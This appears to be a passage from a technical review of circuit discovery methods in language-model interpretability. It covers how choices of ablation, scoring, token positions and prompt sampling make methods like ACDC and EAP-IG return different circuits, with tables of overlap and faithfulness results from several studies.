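The reported edge overlap between ACDC and attribution patching ranges from 0.02 to 0.60, and the overlap between variants of attribution patching ranges from almost 0 to 1. The 0.60 comes from circuits that contain nearly a third of the model, and the 0.02 comes from a comparison that used ten pairs of prompts. None of these studies supports a single figure for how often, or how much, circuit discovery methods disagree. An average would mostly reflect which models, circuit sizes and tasks the researchers chose.

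Most of the evidence compares variants of attribution patching. The direct edge-level comparisons with ACDC come from two studies, one of a single copying task in five related models and the other of a single dataset in two models. Neither study includes a learned mask. Edge Pruning has been compared with hand-found components and the toy OR gate, but those comparisons don't give its edge overlap with ACDC or EAP-IG in a real language model.

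## When two methods answer different questions

Setting everything outside a circuit to zero tests something different from replacing it with activations from a corrupted prompt. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other, so two methods that use different ablations can return different circuits and both be right. The clearest example comes from a model whose algorithm researchers know in advance.

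### One model with two correct circuits

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One Tracr model outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. Conmy and colleagues used this model to test ACDC, and their reference circuit included an edge from the input to the model's one active attention head.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the model uses this edge only for the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation removes this position signal, so the circuit must include the edge to work. Resample ablation replaces the signal with an identical one from another prompt, so the circuit works without the edge.

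Conmy and colleagues designed their reference circuit for zero ablation, but their three algorithms searched with resampling, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues redrew the reference for resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of components. All three then recovered the new reference perfectly.

They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a correct circuit until the researcher specifies the ablation, because the ablation partly determines the task. In the Tracr model, the question is whether the task includes working out token positions. In indirect object identification, the question is whether the circuit must include the mechanism that makes the model output a name. Under zero ablation it must, but mean ablation over similar sentences supplies that mechanism's usual signal, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

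The same reasoning applies to the choice of corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John", so "Mary" appears in both prompts, and an edge that only carries her name has the same signal in both. Wang and colleagues' reference sentences use unrelated names, so a circuit tested against them must also carry the name. Both studies describe the task as indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, but their tests require different edges. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in a test of gender bias, where each way of constructing the corrupted prompts would highlight different components, so they used an average over four kinds of prompt.

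### How much the scores change

Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation experiment:

- the units of the graph, such as heads, neurons or learned features
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- the stand-in value
- the token positions
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore clean signals in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

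They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit as a set of edges, but they got its score of 87% by mean-ablating the heads outside it. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside it, the typical score rose to nearly 150%, so the circuit favored the right name much more strongly than the full model did. Their scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components.

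Smaller details also affected the scores. Scores were higher for one order of the two names than for the other, and they rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. They were also higher when the researchers calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of dividing one average by another. These per-prompt percentages become very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore look good even when agreement on individual prompts is poor.

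Miller and colleagues argue that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit. That is plausible, but these experiments rescore a fixed circuit rather than search for a new one. The comparison by Méloux and colleagues gives some direct evidence on how the test affects which components are selected. On the Llama chat model, changing only the stand-in from the corrupted value to the mean altered the year circuit much more than the subject-verb agreement circuit.

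Circuits in newer models are also sensitive to the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that makes a behavior depend on fewer edges, and tests the resulting circuits with corrupted activations. When mean ablation was used instead, its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from models without the extra training were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of edges was missing. Those that withstood a change of ablation generally kept most of the graph. This makes sense because most of the input to each component in a sparse circuit consists of stand-in values.

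### What each ablation removes

A component's output on prompt $x$ can be split into its average and its deviation from that average:

$$a(x)=\mu+\delta(x).$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance. Zero ablation removes both the mean and the deviation $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The mean depends on the reference prompts, so a mean over sentences from one template preserves more about the task than a mean over general web text.

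Resampling can replace a component's activation with its value on an unrelated prompt or on a corrupted version of the current prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the second procedure counterfactual ablation and introduces a new method, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | Stand-in | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the average and the deviation | nothing |
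| Mean | $\mu$ | differences between prompts | the average signal |
| Resample | value on an unrelated prompt | information about the current prompt | features common to all prompts, plus details of the wrong one |
| Counterfactual | value on the corrupted version | whatever differs between the two versions | everything they share |
| Optimal | the least harmful constant | information about the current prompt | a constant signal |

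Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt performance: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which supplies misleading information. Suppose a model relies on a single component to choose between two equally likely labels. Without the component's information, the best the model can do is give each label a probability of one half. But if the ablation replaces the component's value with one from an input with the other label, the model gives the wrong label a high probability.

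A circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays shows the difference. When Miller and colleagues tested it, mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly the 33% accuracy expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from another sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The original study set out to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a full circuit, so this result does not refute it.

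Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the component's output with the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x;a)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction and $M(x;a)$ its prediction when the component outputs $a$. Gradient descent finds the constant. No other stand-in chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. A random stand-in, for example, has an expected loss equal to an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant.

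On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, optimally ablating a typical component caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other three methods to spoofing. The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. The ranking under counterfactual ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking under optimal ablation, but only 0.59 with the ranking under zero ablation. A method that keeps the highest-ranked components would therefore choose different ones depending on the ablation.

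The choice of ablation also has a large effect on whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The hand-found circuit also came much closer to the best circuits under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower, whereas under the other ablations, circuits smaller than the hand-found one had divergences 84% to 85% lower than it did.

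Li and Janson count this agreement as evidence for their method, since researchers had built the hand-found circuit from a detailed understanding of the model. But Wang and colleagues' own worst-case test had already exposed gaps in that circuit, so matching it is weak support. Well-chosen constants might also activate a mechanism the model does not normally use, though Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks. They found that random circuits did far worse than optimized ones under optimal ablation, with a divergence of 2.72 versus 0.18. The constants alone therefore probably do not create the behavior, but they could still activate a dormant mechanism.

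Optimal ablation is a strong choice for measuring how well the model could do without a component. A researcher who wants to isolate the model's choice between two names has reason to prefer counterfactual ablation, which leaves the rest of the sentence intact. The choice of ablation also limits which algorithms are practical. The best constants for optimal ablation depend on which edges are in the circuit, so recomputing them for every candidate would make ACDC impractical, and EAP has the same problem. Methods that learn a mask can train the constants along with it.

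### Sufficient, necessary and minimal circuits

Two researchers can use the same ablation and still want different things from a circuit. Consider a component with four incoming signals, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output

$$y=a_1a_2+(b_1+b_2-b_1b_2).$$

The first term is a logical AND, which needs both of its signals. The second is the OR gate from the earlier example, which needs only one. On the clean prompt, $y=2$.

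The smallest circuit that preserves this output contains both $a$ edges and one $b$ edge. The smallest set whose removal brings the output to 0 contains one $a$ edge and both $b$ edges. Each set has three edges, but their Jaccard overlap is 1/2. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest set that satisfies their completeness criterion contains every edge of each OR gate but only one edge of each AND gate.

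The direction of patching can have an even larger effect. Noising, which corrupts one edge at a time in a clean run, lowers the output only for the $a$ edges. Denoising, which restores one edge at a time in a corrupted run, raises the output only for the $b$ edges. The two searches return circuits with no edges in common, even though every measurement is exact. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how circuits change during further training, proposes running both searches and combining the results to recover complete gates.

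Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr models. The other four were the indirect-object circuit, a circuit for predicting a later year, one for completing Python documentation and an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. There were three strict tests:

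- Equivalence requires the circuit to outscore the full model on about half the prompts (40% to 60%).
- Independence requires that, once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality requires each edge to matter more than edges from random paths added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
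| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | unclear |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

It is unclear whether the Python circuit passed. The main results list it as a pass, but the appendix excludes it from the circuits that passed and reports that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones.

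Some failures are more serious than others. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly lower on every prompt would fail. The indirect-object circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts. The induction circuit has the best record of the four, but it is the only one Shi and colleagues tested with zero ablation, so the table does not compare the circuits under the same conditions.

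Two more lenient tests compare each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% in the year circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. Both circuits therefore do well on sufficiency but badly on minimality.

How necessary these two circuits appeared depended on the ablation method. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, ablating either circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. A likely reason is that resampling every activation runs the model on the corrupted prompt, an ordinary input, while resampling only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts.

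Testing edges one at a time can also give a different answer from testing them together. In *Circuit Condensation*, the median share of edges that mattered individually was 0% for indirect-object circuits in models without the extra training. Removing every edge that failed an individual test could therefore leave no circuit.

### Circuits with and without token positions

Most automated methods include an edge in the circuit at every token position or at none. They lose information when they add up an edge's scores across positions. An edge that scores 10 at one position and −9 at another has a total of 1 and may drop out of the circuit. An edge that scores 1 at each of 12 positions has a total of 12, so it ranks above an edge with a single score of 10.

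Haklay and colleagues measured how two scoring choices affect which edges rank highest for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Allowing positive and negative scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Using the same scoring rule on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%, so sampling noise explains little of the difference. Ranking edges by their strongest position instead of their total changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different subsets.

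Their method, PEAP, scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores connections between positions by estimating how a head's output would change if one of its queries, keys or values came from the corrupted prompt. To give prompts of different lengths a common set of positions, the researchers divide each prompt into spans by role. In the year task, for example, the subject span is "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another. A language model can define the spans and label the prompts automatically.

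In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position. Part of this reduction follows from the definition, because a circuit that ignores position must include an edge at every position even if the edge matters at only one. Such a circuit can still identify which connections matter somewhere in the prompt, while a position-aware circuit also identifies where they matter. To compute the overlap between the two circuits, a researcher must first discard the positions, and so loses the information that distinguishes them.

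Enforcing token positions also affects whether a published circuit passes a test. The Python-documentation circuit was defined at specific token positions, but the original test did not enforce them. When Miller and colleagues enforced them, the circuit's scores fell sharply, which suggests that its components also matter at positions missing from its description.

### Whether a fixed question removes the disagreement

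These results suggest that different methods should return the same circuit if researchers agree on the graph, prompts, ablation, metric and criterion. The Tracr experiment supports this, since three different algorithms recovered the same circuit once the reference matched the search. But a compiled model is an easy case, because its algorithm is simple and researchers know it in advance.

Holding these choices fixed has become easier. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen discovery algorithms and six kinds of evaluation in one software library. Researchers can also check whether a conclusion depends on the type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. Other choices need the same care, including whether to ablate single edges or a component's whole output.

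In a trained model, however, runs that answer the same question can still find different circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on GPT-2 with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer, and the circuits varied substantially. They did this with both zero and interchange ablation, holding the ablation fixed in each case, so differences in the question cannot explain the variation.

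In the OR gate, either edge alone preserves the output, so there are two correct answers to the question of which smallest circuit does so. Describing the ablation more precisely would not settle which edge to choose. Asking for every edge that can contribute is a different question, and it has one answer, the larger circuit that contains both edges.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran EAP several times on indirect object identification, changing only the names in the prompts. The results changed even though EAP has no random steps. The names are irrelevant to the task as researchers describe it, so the changes came from the particular sample of prompts.

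## When the estimate is noisy or the prompts are mixed

Researchers want a circuit that holds for every prompt of a certain kind, but they can only measure a sample. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. The quantity of interest for an edge $e$ is its average effect,

$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[S(e,x,x')\big],$$

where $S$ is the change in the output when the edge carries its signal from the corrupted prompt $x'$ instead of the clean prompt $x$. A study averages this effect over its own prompts, and a cutoff then turns the averages into a decision about each edge. A new sample gives slightly different averages, which can be enough to replace one edge with another.

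More data reduces this noise. But if the model uses different edges for two wordings of the task, the average still describes a mixture of two circuits.

### Small errors and a hard cutoff

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, for indirect object identification and the year task. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half the mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean.

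These figures are for single prompts, but a circuit depends on averages over prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of an average over $n$ prompts is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. With 100 prompts, this is 5% of the mean for a typical exact effect and 10% for an estimate whose standard deviation equals its mean. Errors this size rarely matter for the strongest edges, but they matter near the cutoff, where many edges have similar scores.

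Suppose that two edges compete for the last place in a circuit, with true averages of 1 and 0.95 and independent, normally distributed errors. The weaker edge then wins this often:

| Prompts | Standard deviation half the mean | Standard deviation equal to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 13% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A larger sample can't remove EAP's approximation error, though, because EAP makes the same error on a given prompt every time. As the sample grows, an edge's average estimated effect settles at a value that can differ from its actual average effect. EAP can therefore return the same circuit from every large sample and still include the wrong edges.

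### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how unstable whole circuits are. For each model and task, they drew 100 random samples of prompts from a dataset, allowing repeats within each sample, and ran EAP-IG on each one. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561, well below the 0.8 they tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

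They also generated entirely new datasets (average overlap 0.790) and paraphrased the prompts (0.799), except for the subject-verb agreement prompts, which are very simple.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
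| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |

The perfect scores in the last row probably come from single-edge circuits, which EAP-IG returned for this task and model in the comparison of settings. Without that row, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. Very small circuits can also exaggerate instability. The indirect-object circuits in the Llama models have around seven edges, and replacing one of them lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.75. Sampling noise can affect larger circuits much less. In Haklay and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, changing the data subset replaced only 3.9% of the top 1% of edges, an overlap of about 0.92.

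The higher average overlaps for new and paraphrased datasets do not show that rewording prompts matters less than resampling them, because the datasets probably also differed in size or composition. Méloux and colleagues take these overlaps as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. But a new dataset of the same size and composition should vary at least as much as a bootstrap sample, so the overlap should not be higher. The quality of the circuits also differed. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, circuit and model disagreed on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but on only 15% with new datasets.

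### Instability and non-identifiability

In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrapped circuits sometimes clustered around more than one value. This could mean that several distinct circuits satisfy the selection criteria, or only that a few edges near the cutoff move in and out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, where estimates change when the data or settings change, from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data and exact computation would leave more than one acceptable circuit. Their experiments measure instability, which is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

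Adding prompts can help tell them apart. In the example of two edges competing for the last place, the ambiguity almost disappears with 10,000 prompts. In the OR gate, it remains however many prompts are added, because either edge is enough on every prompt. Stability doesn't prove that a circuit is unique. If ACDC always tests the OR gate's edges in the same order, it always keeps the same one, even though the other would work equally well.

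Their experiments cover only EAP and its variants. They argue that other methods face the same difficulty, because any method that averages effects over a finite sample and then applies a cutoff can select different edges when those averages fluctuate slightly. They also note that circuits can share a stable core and still have a low Jaccard overlap because their peripheries differ.

### Conductance as a steadier score

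CEAP, the successor to EAP-IG that Wu and colleagues propose, is an attempt to reduce the noise by improving the score. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the corrupted prompt to 1 at the clean prompt, let $a(\alpha)$ be one coordinate of the signal on an edge, and let $M$ be the performance metric. EAP-IG and CEAP score the coordinate as

$$I_{\text{IG}}=\big(a(1)-a(0)\big)\int_0^1\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,d\alpha
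\qquad\text{and}\qquad
I_{\text{cond}}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

and the edge's score is the sum over its coordinates. The right-hand quantity is called conductance. EAP-IG gives every slope along the path the same weight, while conductance weights each slope by how fast the signal is moving at that point.

The difference matters when a signal changes most where the metric is least sensitive to it. Wu and colleagues construct an example with two edges whose contributions are additive. The path has three equal stages.

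| | Signal's movement in each stage | Slope in each stage | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 10/9 | 2/3 |
| Edge 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edge 1 moves mostly in the middle stage, where it has no effect on the output. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3, so it wrongly ranks edge 1 above edge 2.

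Wu and colleagues call the property that EAP-IG lacks additive order preservation. Suppose that the output is a sum of separate functions, $F=\sum_b f_b(y_b)$, where $y_b$ is the signal on edge $b$. Ablating edge $b$ then changes the output by exactly $\Delta f_b$. A score preserves the order if

$$|I(y_1)|>|I(y_2)|\iff|\Delta f_1|>|\Delta f_2|.$$

Conductance has this property because integrating the slope of $f_b$ along the path that the signal actually takes gives $\Delta f_b$ itself.

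The guarantee covers only sums. The OR gate contains a product, and conductance scores each of its edges 1/2, as EAP-IG does, although ablating either edge alone has no effect. CEAP therefore doesn't determine which of two interchangeable edges belongs in the circuit.

For the resampling test, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each set and compared the circuits in pairs. They repeated this for four models, three tasks and a range of circuit sizes, keeping each template (a fixed sentence pattern with slots for names or nouns) separate. CEAP's overlap was higher than EAP-IG's in some cases and about the same in others, a more mixed result than the "substantial" reduction in variance their abstract describes. They present the results as curves for each template, so there is no single figure for the improvement.

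They attribute the greater stability to the better ordering of edges. That is plausible, but the theorem concerns the accuracy of the scores and doesn't limit how much they vary between samples. Better ordering also doesn't guarantee a more faithful circuit, because the scores describe signals moving along a path through the intact model, and ablating the edges outside the circuit changes that path.

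### Prompts that use different circuits

Because Wu and colleagues kept templates separate, their test measured only part of the variation that a mixed dataset contains. If $T$ is the template, the variance of an edge's effect splits into

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid T)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid T]\big).$$

The first term is the average variation among prompts that share a template. The second is the variation between the templates' averages, which reflects real differences in how the model handles the templates. The second term also adds to the sampling noise, because the share of prompts from each template varies between bootstrap samples of a mixed dataset.

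Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts' templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Sampling noise can't explain this because each circuit comes from a single fixed prompt. The overlap within each group also makes it unlikely that single-prompt circuits are arbitrary.

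The two groups may arise because the templates require quite different computations. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so the information is at the position where the model makes its prediction. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model has to carry the information forward from the second word.

Wu and colleagues also swapped these two prompts' circuits, which have an overlap of 0.13. They measured the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong form.

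| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

They conclude that the senators circuit pushes the output for the teachers prompt in the wrong direction. But the edges outside the circuit carry signals from a corrupted prompt that calls for the wrong verb form, so a circuit that did nothing could also score below zero. The result still shows that the senators circuit fails to transfer to the teachers prompt, although the teachers circuit transfers much better to the senators prompt.

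A very poor faithfulness score on one prompt is weaker evidence that the prompt uses a separate circuit. When Wu and colleagues gave each prompt from one agreement template its own circuit, most scores were close to the ideal of 1, but one was off by about 20. Such extreme scores come from dividing by a number near zero, as in Miller and colleagues' tests. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller for these prompts. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing.

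Training a model to use few weights did not make the circuits for different templates overlap more. Wu and colleagues compared two code-writing models with similar test loss, one ordinary and one with 3.7 million nonzero parameters out of 110 million. When the task was to choose a closing quotation mark, the average overlap between circuits from different templates was 0.37 in the ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On a task about the Python keywords "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both. These overlaps are far above the chance level of about 0.03, so the near-zero overlap between the two agreement groups does not occur in every task.

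### Prompt families in indirect object identification

Prompts for indirect object identification also fall into families. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt without patching. Its method, ACC++, starts from the attention heads that directly affect the answer. For each pair of tokens that a head connects, ACC++ finds the upstream signals whose removal would push the attention between them below a threshold, then repeats the search for the heads that sent those signals.

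The prompts used 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for prompts that name the recipient first ("Mary and John ... John gave") and one for those that name the recipient second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). Wording made no clear difference within either cluster. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more and smaller clusters, grouped by wording.

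Franco and colleagues compared a representative circuit from each GPT-2 cluster, choosing the one with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. Both circuits used head 9.9, which copies the answer to the output, but the signals it received differed greatly. When the recipient's name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. That mark could not identify the name when it came first, and head 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and the researchers consider them suggestive but not conclusive.

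ACC++ defines an edge as a connection together with the particular direction in activation space that carries the signal. Two prompts can therefore use the same heads and connections and still have low overlap, which makes the families look more distinct than they would in an ordinary edge graph. This helps with head 9.9, because a list of components would not have shown the difference.

### Why paraphrased prompts can still give a stable circuit

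Differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. Wu and colleagues compared circuits from individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before extracting each circuit. The strongest evidence of separate circuits also comes from subject-verb agreement, the only task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

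Circuits can differ completely between individual prompts and still be identical between datasets. Suppose half the prompts depend on ten edges and the other half on ten different edges, and each edge has an effect of 1 on its own half and 0 on the other. Circuits for two prompts from different halves then share no edges. But in any dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each half, all 20 edges have an average effect of 1/2, so a 20-edge circuit includes them all and is the same for every such dataset.

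If the circuit is limited to ten edges, the edges selected depend on which half of the dataset supplies more prompts to the sample. Two samples can then produce circuits with no edges in common. A mixed dataset can therefore make circuits look very stable or very unstable, depending on how many edges are kept. It could also produce the clusters of overlap values that appeared in GPT-2 small under the bootstrap.

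Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced such combined circuits in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 5% of the edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
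|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 28% of the edges appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. You can't tell from the mixed circuit's high scores that it combines two mechanisms. Mixed circuits don't always score high on both tasks, though. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

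Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can appear in countless templates, and in the conference abstract they call it impossible. But the mixed circuits in this experiment show that one circuit can cover several mechanisms if the sample includes them all, so the difficulty lies with templates that the sample leaves out.

### Grouping prompts before the search

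Rai and colleagues next looked for different mechanisms within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the vocabulary. Vocabulary can matter even when the sentence pattern stays the same, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' comparison of rare and common tokens. Rai and colleagues then tested each variant's circuit on related variants. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for seven.

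The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. A transfer counts as a failure if the borrowed circuit scores lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test. Rai and colleagues estimated that noise by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so their estimate leaves out the variation from finding the circuit again with other prompts. Some circuits were also better than others. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from prompts that mention the recipient second scored higher on four other variants than those variants' own circuits did. On prompts with the opposite name order, it scored 0.55, close to the native circuit's 0.59. The circuit for the opposite order scored only 0.52 on recipient-second prompts, where the native circuit scored 0.85. The two name orders formed separate clusters in Franco and colleagues' analysis, but their edge-level circuits transfer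 much better in one direction than the other.

Edge overlap adds little evidence of separate mechanisms, since its median was 0.45 for the pairs that failed in both directions and about 0.55 for the rest. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, so much of the structural difference between variants could be sampling noise. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. In all three models, these include the change from names to labels such as "Person X" in indirect object identification.

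Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before searching for circuits. Their version has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these patterns to 20 dimensions and sort the prompts into clusters with similar patterns.
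4. Run an ordinary circuit discovery method on each cluster.

This worked well when the prompts came from different tasks. In GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts into seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. For the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, it also put most prompts from the two variants into different clusters. The resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants for four of the seven pairs, compared with two for randomly chosen groups.

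For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Within a task, Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the automatic criterion split the data too finely. A researcher who doesn't know how many mechanisms to expect couldn't set the number this way. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, since the method relies on the same attribution scores whose errors make circuits unstable.

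## When several circuits are equally valid

Better estimates and carefully sorted prompts cannot settle every disagreement between circuits. The OR gate, for example, has two equally good smallest circuits. It is hard to find out how often language models have such ties, because they have too many subsets of edges for researchers to check them all, as they can in a network with only a few neurons.

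### Every circuit in a small network

A year before their study of stability, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small multilayer perceptrons on logic gates and searched them exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies for explaining a network. The circuit-first strategy finds a part of the network that does the task and then interprets it. They listed the possible subgraphs, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that got every answer right. For each of these perfect circuits, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate whose value matches the neuron's activation.

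In the algorithm-first strategy, the researcher starts with a formula, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate set of neurons, the researcher copies their activations from a run on one input into a run on another, makes the same swap in the formula, and compares the two outputs. The alignment is perfect if the outputs match for every pair of inputs.

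The example network contains 85 perfect circuits. They have an average of 536 valid readings each as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. Méloux and colleagues also tried two XOR formulas and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each formula.

As the networks' hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

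However, the counts overstate the number of different mechanisms. If a circuit works and ten other edges make no difference to it, there are 1,024 perfect circuits, one for each subset of those ten edges. Preferring small circuits would remove these redundant variants, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation either.

Many of the gate readings are also closely related. In one circuit with 24 valid readings, a neuron in the second layer has its lowest activation when the inputs differ, a higher one when both are 0, and the highest when both are 1. A cutoff between the lowest and middle levels makes the neuron a detector of equal inputs, while a cutoff between the middle and highest levels makes it an AND gate. Even with the same cutoff, two readings can agree on every actual input and differ only in what the neuron would do if the neurons feeding it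 took a combination of values that no input produces.

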